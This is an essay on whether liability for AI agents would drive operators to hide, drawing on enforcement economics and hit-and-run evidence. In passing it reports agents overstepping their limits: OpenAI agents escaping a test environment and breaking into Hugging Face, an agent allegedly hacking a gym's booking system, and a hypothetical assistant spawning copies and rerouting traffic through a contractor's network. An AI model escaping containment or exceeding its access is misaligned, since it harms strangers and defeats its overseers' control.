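# Would liability for AI agents make operators hide? The incentive to conceal, and how enforcement deals with concealment in other crime

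## Who is liable for an AI agent, and the claim that liability makes operators hide

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on computers or online over many steps with little human direction. Whereas a chatbot answers a question, an agent receives a goal, draws up a plan and uses tools such as a web browser or a payment account to carry it out. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots. Agents already order groceries, book flights and write software. When an agent does harm, liability law decides who, if anyone, must pay for it or face punishment. Some people want that law to be much stricter for agents. One objection is that the people who run agents would then put their effort into staying hidden instead of running them carefully.

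### The parties behind an agent

A single agent usually involves several people and companies. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and controls its instructions and accounts. The model provider runs the AI model the agent uses and keeps the customer's account records. A host rents out the computers that run the rest of the agent's software, and a platform is the website or service where the agent acts, such as a shop, a booking system or a code repository. Firms that sell agents mostly take the model from an outside provider or adapt one from an open-source project, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). If the agent uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, there may be no model provider.

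In the easy cases, the operator is a business with its name on the website. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told a passenger they could claim a bereavement discount after the trip, and the airline then refused to pay it. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for everything on its site, including the chatbot, as Haykel (2025) recounts in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*.

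Liability is less clear in an Australian case, in which a user asked an agent to get a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took away another customer's place, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Four parties might share liability for such an act: the company that made the model, the cloud company, the business that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task.

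### Kinds of liability

Civil liability means paying compensation or obeying a court's order, while criminal liability means a conviction, with a fine or prison. Under a negligence rule, defendants are liable for harm only if they took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, they are liable even if they were careful, as owners of straying cattle commonly are.

Vicarious liability makes one party answer for what another does on its behalf. The usual example is an employer, who is liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs. It is unclear whether the doctrine carries over to software. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* argues that even if a court accepted the AI provider as the agent's employer, it would still have to decide what the program's "employment" covers.

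A plaintiff can plead several kinds of liability in one complaint. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in June 2026 for negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. A separate criminal investigation had begun in April, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

The case for liability is that AI agents can harm strangers, who, unlike customers, cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, argues that developers, deployers and users will spend too little on protecting these strangers without policy intervention.

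### The law at the end of 2026

The main AI-specific statute Congress has passed, the Take It Down Act, deals with intimate images, not agents, so Americans harmed by an AI agent mostly have to sue under older law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful. A plaintiff would then have to prove that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system.

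Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, can handle agents with some targeted changes. Haykel sees more obstacles. Developers, deployers and users all influence what an agent does, which makes it hard to prove who caused the harm and who should have foreseen it, and there is no settled standard of care. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a victim who was even one percent at fault recovers nothing. In Europe, by contrast, a directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. These differences affect whether liability makes operators hide, because an operator who will probably never have to pay has little reason to.

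California's suit against OpenAI will put some of these liability questions before a judge. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. On 16 November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

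Bonta also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If a court counted each of those as one violation, the penalties would total about $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court orders, the profits and the way a judge counts violations matter far more. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

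Soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, a post on the forum LessWrong, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposed a much simpler rule, under which whoever deploys an AI is liable for its acts as if the deployer had done them. (Despite the title, this is strict liability. "No-fault" usually refers to compensation funds such as New Zealand's.) The rule would cover crimes as well as civil wrongs. Where a crime requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it, even if no human did. OpenAI would therefore be treated like a human who had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic would be liable for its model Claude even when running it on Google's machines, and Google would be liable for the Chinese model Kimi if it ran Kimi on its own machines. A private person who runs DeepSeek, at home or on rented computers, would be liable for whatever it does.

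Many readers objected to criminal liability. One agreed that a dog's owner should pay the medical bills of anyone it bites, but called it "deranged" to treat the owner as having intentionally bitten the victim. Others pointed out that prosecutors seldom charge a company over one employee's isolated misconduct, so the rule would treat companies more harshly for what their software does than for what their staff do.

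### The objection in four premises

The claim that rules like this would drive operators into hiding appears in fragments. The full argument below is reconstructed from them and needs four premises.

1. Liability makes it more costly for an operator to be known.
2. Operators can hide cheaply.
3. Enough of them would hide who would otherwise have stayed in view.
4. The loss in detection outweighs the gain in care.

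The first premise is hard to deny for anyone who expects liability to work at all, since it follows from the economic principle that people put more effort into avoiding heavier penalties. The fourth is the hardest to establish, because a rule can reduce total harm even if some operators hide. For illustration, if a new rule led visible operators to halve the harm their agents do, while those who hid became twice as harmful as before, total harm would fall as long as fewer than a third of operators hid. Different numbers would move that threshold, and the victims of hidden operators would still go without compensation.

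Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) come closest to stating the claim in full, in *How to Count AIs*. They imagine a household that lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and calls in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's, and nobody can work out which agent arranged that or on whose behalf. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that everyone who makes or uses AIs knows they risk liability, so each will prefer, "all other things equal", that the AIs' acts be hard to trace back. They also think the trail is easy to cover, since starting one more copy of a model is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or creating a corporate one.

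That supports the first premise and part of the second. A fresh copy of an agent obscures which program acted, but the copy still runs on somebody's computer or account, and somebody pays for it. Arbel and colleagues offer less support for the third premise, because a preference that holds when all else is equal may vanish once hiding takes money and effort. They do not weigh the detection lost to hiding against the extra care that liability would bring. Their practical conclusion is nearly the reverse of the objection. They argue that because people will want to obscure who is responsible, the law should tie agents' acts to registered companies whose human owners are on record.

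Commenters on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* raised two similar objections. The first is about open-weight models. One commenter argued that if Anthropic had unlimited liability for everything Claude did, it would either shut down or look for ways to let customers run the model themselves, which means giving them the files. Strict liability would thus create "an enormous incentive for open weights". The post's author replied that whoever runs the model still carries the risk, and that frontier models are difficult to run on a laptop. The commenter answered that renting suitable computers takes little more than an account. The author is right that whoever runs the model would be liable, but the reply is less convincing about who would pay, because a thousand small operators are harder to find than one large provider and have less money.

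Operators could also use shell companies to avoid liability. An individual could set up a limited-liability company solely to run an agent, and a large firm could spin one off to take on the liability for a dangerous model. Strictly speaking, this is a way of being judgment-proof, which means having too little money, or being too far out of reach, for a court award to matter. But it can also hide the operator, because many American states do not require such companies to disclose their owners, as Arbel and colleagues note. Courts can "pierce the veil" and make owners pay personally when a company has inadequate funds or its form masks a fraud, but this only helps a victim who can find out who the owners are.

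### Criminals, companies and careless individuals

The four premises fare differently with different operators, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Someone who sets an agent to steal passwords or empty bank accounts already faces prison, and so already has a strong reason to hide. A new rule that let civil courts award damages as well would probably cause very little additional concealment. It would also do little good against such people, since a duty of care does not make a fraudster careful. Anonymous criminals with AI agents certainly exist or soon will, but that is not evidence that stricter liability would produce more of them.

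A known company such as OpenAI could hardly have stayed anonymous after the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI announced the incident itself on 21 July. Such a company can still conceal what happened, though. In the complaint that Smalley quotes, California alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI describes its effort as extensive and transparent.

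For companies, the kind of liability may matter as much as the amount. A commenter on the LessWrong proposal observed that a negligence rule can discourage a firm from studying its own models, because a firm that finds a risk and deploys anyway has produced evidence against itself. Strict liability removes that worry, since the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness, but the firm still has a reason to conceal the harm or its agent's part in it.

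The objection that liability makes operators hide is most plausible for people who mean no harm but run an agent badly, such as the Australian gym-goer, or the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on a software developer. These people have no criminal intent for a prosecutor to prove and are rarely worth suing, so strict liability would be a real change for them and might tempt them to use an account under a false name.

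Yet such people can also easily take care, by giving the agent access to less or checking on it more often. And they have to decide early whether to hide, because nobody knows in advance which run will go wrong. By the time one does, the model provider already holds the account records, unless the agent used an open-weight model. To be safe from liability, a careless operator would have to run every agent anonymously from the first day, in case of an accident that may never happen.

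## How a heavier penalty changes the incentive to hide

Economists have modelled how offenders respond to penalties since the 1960s, but for most of that time their models did not include hiding. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968, Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to get more out of it than out of spending the same time and money on something else. The deterrent is the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught and convicted, p, multiplied by the penalty, S. A 10% chance of paying $100,000 is an expected penalty of $10,000, and so is a 1% chance of paying $1 million.

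Becker therefore recommended that governments save money by catching very few offenders and fining those few enormously. Catching people takes police, prosecutors and courts, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to the state.

### What Malik and Sanchirico added

But offenders can also change p, their chance of getting caught. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik 1990) models offenders who can pay to lower it. Economists call this detection avoidance, and it amounts to concealment. A higher fine may cost the state nothing, but it makes offenders spend more on hiding, and society gets nothing for that money. Malik concluded that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one.

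Sanchirico (2006) generalized the point in *Detection Avoidance*. A penalty discourages violations, but it also encourages those who still commit them to try harder to avoid getting caught. If the fine is $100,000, cutting the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to the offender. If the fine doubles, the same cut is worth $2,000. Cesare Beccaria expressed the same idea in 1764, when he wrote that savage punishments drive people to commit further crimes to escape the penalty for the first.

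The principle applies only to people who offend despite the penalty, because anyone the penalty deters has nothing to hide. If a heavier penalty doubled what each remaining offender spent on hiding but deterred two thirds of offenders, total spending on hiding would fall.

### One act

An example shows how much deterrence survives. Suppose that an offender who spends e dollars on concealment has a chance of getting caught of

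p(e) = 0.5 · exp(−e/10,000).

With no concealment, the chance of being caught is 50%, and every $6,900 or so spent on hiding halves it. The numbers are invented, but in these models each extra dollar usually helps less than the one before.

The offender wants to minimize the total cost, e + p(e)S, and so keeps spending until the last dollar on hiding saves exactly one dollar of expected penalty. With this curve, that happens when p(e)S = $10,000, for any penalty above $20,000. Below that, hiding is not worth the money. Above it, the best amount to spend is e = 10,000 · ln(S/20,000).

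| Penalty | Spent on hiding | Chance of getting caught | Expected penalty | Total cost | Total cost if hiding were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $0 | 50% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $100,000 | $16,100 | 10% | $10,000 | $26,100 | $50,000 |
| $1 million | $39,100 | 1% | $10,000 | $49,100 | $500,000 |

Increasing the penalty tenfold, from $100,000 to $1 million, less than doubles the offender's total cost, from $26,100 to $49,100. The increase deters anyone to whom the act is worth an amount between those two totals. Victims of the acts that still happen are no better off as a group. If the penalty is paid as compensation, one victim in ten used to collect $100,000, and now one in a hundred collects $1 million. Each remaining offender spends the extra $23,000 on disguise.

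Hiding weakens the deterrent here but doesn't reverse it, for any curve. Stanley (1995), in *Radar Detectors, Fixed and Variable Costs of Crime*, proves that a heavier penalty never reduces an offender's overall loss from a single act. If a better level of concealment did reduce that loss, the same level would have meant an even smaller loss under the lighter penalty, so the offender would already have chosen it.

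In Sanchirico's version of the argument, each extra dollar of a small increase in the penalty adds p dollars to the offender's total cost. In the example, another $1,000 on a penalty of $100,000 adds about $100, while another $1,000 on a penalty of $1 million adds about $10. Raising the penalty still deters people who have already spent money on hiding, but each further increase deters them less.

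As long as an operator is considering only one act and investigators keep up their efforts, stricter liability cannot lead to more harmful acts, however good the disguises are. The claim that it would backfire outright therefore requires at least one of those conditions to fail.

### Many acts behind one disguise

One candidate is concealment that the offender can use again. Take a different curve, on which hiding can become perfect at an affordable price:

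p(e) = 0.5 · (1 − e/10,000)², for e up to 10,000.

An offender who spends the full $10,000 on hiding is untraceable. If the penalty is $20,000, the offender does best to spend $5,000, which leaves a 12.5% chance of getting caught. The expected penalty is then $2,500, for a total cost of $7,500. If the penalty rises to $100,000, the offender does best to spend $9,000, which leaves a 0.5% chance of getting caught. The expected penalty falls to $500, but the total cost rises to $9,500.

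As before, the heavier penalty makes the first act more expensive. But once the disguise has been paid for, a further act under the same cover costs only the expected penalty for that act, which is $500, down from $2,500 under the lighter penalty. Someone who could make $1,000 from a second act would therefore commit it only under the heavier penalty.

A heavier penalty makes a further act cheaper if the added concealment lowers p by a larger proportion than the law raises S. This happens with the second curve. With the first curve, the two changes cancel out exactly, and a further act costs $10,000 at either penalty.

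Stanley got the idea from a brother who responded to higher speeding fines by buying a radar detector and then sped more. In Stanley's numerical example, a driver has two opportunities to speed, one worth 40 and the other worth 10. Police always catch a speeding driver who has no detector, but catch one who has a detector only 30% of the time. The detector costs 15, and speeding takes effort worth 1 each time. When the fine is 10, the driver does not buy the detector and speeds once. When it is 20, the driver buys the detector and speeds twice. At 40, the driver buys the detector but speeds only once, and at 100, the driver neither buys the detector nor speeds.

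The perverse effect therefore occurs only in a middle range of fines, and Stanley takes this as a reason to consider very high ones. Drivers with little money are an exception. A driver who has only 20 treats every fine above 20 as a fine of 20, and so keeps the detector and speeds twice however high the fine is. Judgment-proof operators would respond to heavier damages in the same way.

Nussim and Tabbach (2009) show in *Deterrence and avoidance*, as a general result, that heavier punishment can increase crime if enough offenders respond by hiding better instead of switching to legal activities. Both responses reduce their expected punishment. More policing can increase crime for the same reason. Making legal activities more rewarding, by contrast, reduces both crime and hiding because people then have more to lose by offending.

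Operators of AI agents can often reuse a disguise. They can run ten agents as easily as one from an account under a false name or a server rented anonymously. An operator who plans this from the start will also buy a better disguise, since it protects against ten penalties. On the first curve, an operator who commits ten acts with a $100,000 penalty each will buy exactly as much concealment as one who commits a single act with a $1 million penalty. The total cost is $49,100, or about $4,900 per act, compared with $26,100 for an operator who commits only one act with a $100,000 penalty.

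That calculation understates the operator's risk because it treats each act as a separate gamble. If all ten agents run from one account, whoever traces one of them may well have traced all ten. With a 1% chance of exposure per act, the chance that at least one of ten acts exposes the operator is 9.6%, and the operator then owes $1 million. The expected penalty is $95,600 instead of $10,000. An operator who foresaw this would pay for better cover, or split the agents among several disguises and lose the savings from sharing one. A shared disguise therefore keeps the cost of further harm low only if tracing one act does not expose the others.

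A heavy penalty regains much of its force if a small chance of getting caught remains no matter how much the offender spends on hiding. Suppose that in the first example the offender cannot remove five percentage points of that chance at any price, perhaps because a bank keeps a record of who paid. The offender can reduce only the other 45. At a penalty of $1 million, the expected penalty is then $60,000 instead of $10,000, and the total cost is $98,100, twice what it was.

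Making concealment less effective also does more than raising the penalty. If an offender facing a $100,000 penalty had to spend $20,000 to achieve what $10,000 achieves on the first curve, their total cost would rise by $12,200 to $38,300. Doubling the penalty instead would add only $6,900. Less effective concealment would also double the amount victims can expect to receive per act, from $10,000 to $20,000, while the heavier penalty would leave it unchanged. Tabbach and Nussim, in *Controlling Avoidance*, therefore consider regulating concealment in advance as well as punishing it afterwards.

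### When investigators give up, or fall behind

A heavier penalty can also increase crime among people who act only once, if it leads investigators to do less. Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, model a contest in which offenders choose how much to hide and an enforcement authority chooses how hard to look. If the authority's effort stays the same, a heavier penalty increases concealment and reduces crime, as in the first example. Crime can rise only if the authority cuts its effort by enough to outweigh the heavier penalty.

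An authority might investigate less if hiding makes each hour of investigation less productive. For example, a police unit that used to identify a suspect in a week might now need three months because everyone uses better tools to hide, and it may reasonably decide to open fewer cases. Friehe and Miceli find that a heavier penalty always reduces crime when more concealment instead makes more investigation worthwhile.

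Langlais (2006) finds in *Detection avoidance and deterrence* that harsher policies can lead to fewer arrests and more crime, yet the highest possible fine can still be the efficient choice. This happens when offenders' efforts to hide respond more to the frequency of punishment than to its severity. Part of the explanation is that models in this tradition count offenders' gains as well as victims' losses, so they can imply that the law deters too many acts and that a few more crimes would bring society closer to the ideal number. That reasoning makes some sense for parking violations, but it is harder to accept when an agent has broken into a company's servers.

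*Dynamic monitoring of adaptive fraud* (Baha, 2022) models the contest between a fraudster and an inspector over time. The fraudster can secretly develop a technology that makes fraud undetectable, and the inspector can pay for research to regain the ability to detect it. The inspector does so once it is confident enough that the fraudster has the technology. Heavily fining or closely monitoring the fraud that is still detectable pushes the fraudster to develop the technology, which starts an arms race and can raise the average amount of fraud.

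These results show only what can happen. Each depends on how much protection an extra dollar of concealment buys or on how an enforcement agency reacts, and theory alone does not establish either for operators of AI agents.

### Taking care instead

So far the offender has known in advance that the act was a violation and has chosen whether to commit it. Careless operators can also reduce their expected liability by preventing the accident.

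Under strict liability, an operator's expected payment is the chance of an accident, times the chance that someone identifies the operator, times the damages. Care reduces the chance of an accident, while concealment reduces the chance of identification. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident during the year, and a victim would have a 90% chance of finding out who ran it. The operator can spend $4,000 to restrict and monitor the agent, which cuts the chance of an accident to 2%. The operator can also spend another $4,000 to hide, which cuts the chance of identification to 20%. The table gives the operator's total expected cost.

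| The operator's choice | Damages of $200,000 | Damages of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $18,000 | $90,000 |
| Care only | $7,600 | $22,000 |
| Hiding only | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| Both | $8,800 | $12,000 |

When damages are $200,000, the operator does best to take care and stay visible. An operator who has taken care would spend $4,000 on hiding to save $2,800. Care and hiding each reduce the liability the operator can expect to pay, so doing one makes the other less worthwhile.

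At $1 million, the heavier penalty makes this operator hide as well as take care, whereas the objection predicts that hiding would replace care. Accidents stay as rare as before, but four in five victims never find out whom to sue.

Because the chance of an accident and the chance of identification are multiplied together, an operator choosing between care and hiding at equal cost does better with whichever cuts its own chance by the larger factor. Here, care divides the risk of an accident by five, and hiding divides the risk of identification by four and a half. If hiding worked a little better and cut the chance of identification to 10%, an operator facing $200,000 in damages would hide and take no care, as the objection describes. If damages rose to $1 million, the same operator would both hide and take care. Only an operator who can become almost untraceable for little money has no reason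 to take care at any realistic level of damages.

The number of agents also matters. If the operator runs ten such agents and has to pay for care separately for each, care costs $40,000 and leaves $36,000 in expected liability, for a total of $76,000. One disguise for all ten costs $4,000 and leaves $40,000 in expected liability, so hiding is much cheaper at $44,000. But much of what makes an agent safer can also be reused. If the operator can write one set of permissions and apply it to all ten, care again costs $4,000, and the total of $40,000 is less than the total for hiding.

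These sums leave out some advantages of care. An agent that does not delete strangers' files is also less likely to delete the operator's own. Hiding also makes work harder. Sanchirico describes how people who avoid writing things down, for fear of creating evidence, forget what they agreed in meetings and have to redo work. An operator who keeps no logs of an agent's actions will have the same difficulty when the agent starts to behave oddly.

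Once something has gone wrong, however, the balance shifts towards concealment. The operator may still be able to limit the damage, but only at the expense of time that could go into covering up. Sanchirico's example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. In 2001, according to the US government, Andersen told its Enron auditors to make the firm's document policy a priority, even though they were already short of time to deal with Enron's accounting problems. They shredded paper in unprecedented quantities and deleted at least three times as many electronic files as usual. (A court convicted the firm of obstruction of justice, and the Supreme Court later reversed the conviction because of faulty jury instructions.)

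### Negligence gives careful operators less to hide

The choice between care and concealment also depends on the liability rule. A careful operator can still gain from being unidentifiable under strict liability, but not under negligence, where taking enough care already frees it from liability. In the example with damages of $1 million, an operator under a negligence rule would therefore spend $4,000 on care and nothing on disguise.

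Several papers support this reasoning. *Precaution v. avoidance* finds that negligence is the better rule when people who cause accidents can invest both in care and in escaping liability. Deffains and Rouillon (2018), in *Economics of Liability Precaution versus Avoidance*, find that only negligence is efficient under these conditions. They argue that a country that uses strict liability anyway should set damages so that the average payment, counting defendants who escape, is less than the harm, whereas the usual advice is to raise damages to make up for those who escape. Friehe (2010), in *On Avoidance Activities After Accidents*, finds that punitive damages, which exceed the harm done, can leave society worse off when defendants can hide.

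Under a negligence rule, a court has to find out how careful the operator was, which weakens the argument for negligence. Malik considered a similar idea, sparing offenders whose act did more good than harm, since people who expect no penalty have no reason to hide. Sanchirico answers that offenders would then hide the facts that decide whether they deserve to be spared. A negligence rule would likewise give careless operators a reason to hide evidence about the agent's permissions, even though it removes careful operators' reason to hide who they are. It also gives a careful operator no reason to run fewer agents, although even a well-supervised agent will sometimes do damage.

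### Can the cost of hiding be useful?

Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, argues that the law should sometimes encourage offenders to spend money on avoiding punishment, because the deterrence this creates can replace some of the deterrence from imprisonment. Offenders who spend $16,100 on disguises lose that money whether or not they are caught, so the expense itself discourages offending. It also costs the state nothing, whereas prison is expensive.

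Sanchirico agrees that offenders treat a dollar spent escaping a penalty much like a dollar of penalty, but counts the spending on concealment as waste. Whether that waste is worthwhile depends on the punishment it replaces. Tabbach finds that Malik's argument against the highest possible penalty holds when fines are the only punishment, but that when prison is the only punishment, the longest possible sentence is best.

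For AI agents, this makes the argument stronger in criminal law than in civil law. Damages go to the person who was hurt, so they are not wasted. If an operator spends $16,100 on false identities instead of paying a victim, the operator may be equally deterred, but the victim is $16,100 worse off.

### People who do not calculate

Real operators are unlikely to minimise e + p(e)S. Sanchirico cites critics such as Paul Robinson and John Darley, who question whether potential offenders know the law, judge costs and benefits correctly or decide rationally. Misjudgments also matter more when penalties are heavy. Someone who thinks the chance of getting caught is 2% when it is 1% overestimates the expected penalty by $1,000 if the penalty is $100,000, and by $10,000 if it is $1 million.

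Fear of a ruinous loss also changes the result. The person in the examples is indifferent between losing $10,000 for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Most people would much rather lose the $10,000. For them, the heavier penalty deters more than the first example suggests and gives them a stronger reason to buy a disguise. In practice, people's responses vary a great deal. Rivera cites a 2017 review in which Chalfin and McCrary describe the relationship between deterrence and crime as very unstable. Rivera also extends Becker's model so that the response depends on people's needs and job prospects.

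Becker reported that people with experience of the courts commonly believe that changing the chance of conviction affects crime more than changing the punishment does. He could find no prominent theory that explained this. Concealment alone does not explain it either. In the first example, doubling an offender's initial chance of getting caught has exactly the same effect as doubling the penalty, because the offender responds to both by hiding more.

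Careless operators' most likely mistake is to think that nothing will go wrong. Suppose the operator with one agent and damages of $200,000 believes the chance of an accident is 1% when it is really 10%. They expect to lose $1,800 if they do nothing, so neither care nor concealment seems worth $4,000, and they run the agent carelessly under their own name. If damages rose to $1 million, they would expect to lose $9,000. The heavier penalty would lead them to take care but not to hide, because care alone would be their cheapest response.

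## What hit-and-run driving shows about penalties and flight

A driver who has just hit someone is in much the same position as a careless operator whose agent has just done damage. The driver usually did not mean to cause harm, and can either stay to answer for it or leave before being identified. Castriota and Tonin (2019) point out in *Stay or Flee?* that most of those who flee are ordinary people without criminal records. Police also record many hit-and-runs, so researchers can check whether the offence became more or less common after a law changed.

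In the United States, drivers fled from 15% of the crashes that police recorded in 2023, or 919,292 crashes, and 2,872 people died in those crashes, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Understanding the Increase in Fatal Hit-and-Run Crashes* (2026). A quarter of the pedestrians killed on American roads that year were hit-and-run victims. Fleeing can itself cause a death, because the victim waits longer for help.

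The objection to liability for AI agents is that penalties for the harm itself give operators a reason to hide. If that is right, more drivers should flee when the law sets harsher penalties for those found to have caused a crash.

### Tougher laws on drunk driving

From 16 March 1983, driving in Ohio with a blood alcohol level of 0.10% was an offence in itself. Before then, the law only presumed that a driver at that level was drunk, and the driver could argue back, for example by blaming an ear infection for a failed balance test. Many drivers bargained their way to a lesser charge. The new law hardly changed the minimum penalties, but it raised the risk of conviction for a drunk driver who stayed at the scene.

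In *Drunken Driving, Hit-and-Runs, and Bribery*, Theroux and Umbeck analysed more than 450,000 accident reports from January 1982 to June 1983. After the change, a driver in an accident was about 20% less likely to have been drinking, allowing for factors such as the time of day, the driver's age and sex, and local unemployment. But hit-and-runs by drunk drivers rose by about 8% while those by sober drivers fell by about 15%, so drunk drivers' hit-and-runs rose by 27% relative to sober drivers'. Umbeck told TIME that the higher the penalty, "the more there is to gain by leaving the scene".

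The two effects are percentages of different things, so comparing them takes some arithmetic. Police caught only about a third of fleeing drivers, and they could not tell whether the rest were drunk. Suppose there were 1,000 drinking drivers on record before the new law, including 100 (an invented figure) who had fled and been caught. At that catch rate, another 200 would have got away. The table shows what happens if the number on record falls by 20%, police still catch a third of those who flee, and flight rises by either 8% or 27%.

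| | Before | After, flight up 8% | After, flight up 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking drivers on record | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Caught after fleeing (included above) | 100 | 108 | 127 |
| Got away | 200 | 216 | 254 |
| All drinking drivers in accidents | 1,200 | 1,016 | 1,054 |
| Share who fled | 25% | 32% | 36% |

On these assumptions, the law prevents between 146 and 184 drunk-driving accidents and adds between 24 and 81 hit-and-runs. Even with the larger increase in hit-and-runs, the gain would disappear only if at least 370 of the original 1,000 had been caught after fleeing, or if fleeing drivers had become much harder to catch. Theroux and Umbeck also conclude that unsolved hit-and-runs did not rise enough to explain the fall in drunk driving. However, people hit by drunk drivers were less likely to learn who had hit them.

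A drunk driver could also bribe the other party to delay calling the police until the driver had sobered up. Theroux and Umbeck looked at minor night-time accidents that happened away from traffic and were reported to the police late. Officers recorded alcohol in 35 of 70 such accidents before the law and in 4 of 13 after it. Bribery would produce such a drop, but 13 accidents are too few to establish that it did.

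The Ohio study has other weaknesses. It covers only three and a half months under the new law, and researchers have found that the effects of drunk-driving laws tend to fade. It has no comparison state. It also relies on officers' judgments of who had been drinking, and officers could judge a driver who had fled only if they caught the driver quickly.

French and Gumus (2024), in *Hit-and-Run or Hit-and-Stay?*, count deaths, which avoids the problem of uncaught drivers. They studied all 50 states from 1982 to 2008, a period in which most states lowered the alcohol limit from 0.10% to 0.08%. Thirty-two states did so only after the federal government threatened their highway funding, so their own hit-and-run figures probably had little to do with the timing. After allowing for nationwide changes and each state's own trend, French and Gumus found that the lower limit was associated with 8.3%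 more hit-and-run deaths, about 122 a year across the country, and no detectable change in other road deaths.

This result looks worse for liability than Ohio's, since more people fled and nobody seems to have driven more safely. But the lower limit could have saved several times 122 lives without the study detecting it. Hit-and-runs caused only about 4% of road deaths in those years, and the margin of error for all the other deaths is a little over 2% either way, or more than 900 deaths a year.

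The study also cannot show that the additional fleeing drivers were drunk. Hit-and-run deaths rose most clearly at weekends and in cities, as expected if drinking were the reason, but they also rose in the daytime, which surprised French and Gumus. They suggest that police may have enforced traffic law more strictly overall, which would also have given sober drivers without a valid licence a reason to flee. The size of the effect also depends on the years studied. An earlier analysis by French and Gumus, covering 1990 to 2010, put the increase at 13–16%.

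Drivers also seem more likely to flee when they expect to be blamed. French and Gumus cite research from Mexico, where the penal code presumes that the driver is guilty whatever the circumstances and 90% of crashes were recorded as hit-and-runs. In Shanghai, drivers stayed more often when something like bad weather made the crash seem not to be their fault. Both findings fit the theoretical argument that people who expect a court to clear them have less reason to hide, though neither isolates the effect of a liability rule.

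### Darkness, and heavier penalties for fleeing

Lawmakers can also punish flight itself or make escape harder. Castriota and Tonin compare these approaches using data on more than 4.5 million accidents in Italy from 1996 to 2016, each of which injured or killed at least one person. Drivers fled from about 0.6% of them.

Daylight helps witnesses read a number plate, so the study used changes in daylight to measure how the chance of getting caught affects drivers' decisions to flee. When the clocks change, the same two hours of the day suddenly become lighter or darker, while people's routines stay much the same. An extra hour of darkness raised the share of drivers who fled by 0.13 percentage points, or 23%. The share who fled did not change at times of day when the light stayed the same.

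Comparing summer with winter gave a similar result. Between 6 and 8 in the evening, when it is light in summer and dark in winter, drivers fled from 0.47% of accidents in summer and 0.79% in winter. There was no such difference in the early afternoon or late at night. By this method, each hour of darkness made drivers 14–18% more likely to flee. Some of this increase may reflect a different mix of accidents, since pedestrians are harder to see in the dark and drivers flee more often after hitting one. The share of accidents involving young men, who flee most, did not change when the clocks changed.

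Italy twice increased the penalty for fleeing in those years. In 2003, the maximum rose from three months in prison or a €310 fine to twelve months or a €2,500 fine. In 2016, a new law added between a third and two thirds to the sentence of a driver who killed or seriously injured someone and fled, with a minimum of five years. Castriota and Tonin compared the 280 days before and after each change and found no significant drop in flight. Weaker policing does not seem to explain the 2016 result, because the number of highway patrols held steady.

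One possible reason is that drivers in shock do not think about sentencing law, even after a publicity campaign. Another is that people with no criminal record dread any time in prison and care less about how long it lasts.

The evidence on penalties, however, is weaker than the evidence on darkness. Both laws applied to the whole country, so there was no unaffected region for comparison, and a slow change in behaviour would not show up within 280 days. The 2016 law also increased the penalties for causing death or serious injury, so it may have given drivers a new reason to flee along with the new reason to stay. The abstract of the journal version (Castriota and Tonin, 2023) reports the effect of darkness but does not mention the penalties.

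Grembek and Griswold (2012), in *On the legal deterrence of pedestrian hit-and-run collisions*, compared US states' legal sanctions with their rates of pedestrian hit-and-runs. They found no significant deterrent effect from either the severity or the certainty of the sanctions. But states with many hit-and-runs may pass tougher laws in response, which would hide any deterrence in such a comparison.

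### Making it safer to stay

Some drivers have more to lose from meeting the police than the accident alone would cost them. An undocumented migrant without a licence may face deportation, and may have to pay over $1,000 to recover an impounded car. In fatal crashes, 15% of unlicensed drivers leave the scene, compared with 1.7% of licensed drivers, according to figures that Amuedo-Dorantes and Dziadula (2023) cite in *How Does Granting Driving Privileges to Undocumented Migrants Affect Traffic Fatalities?*

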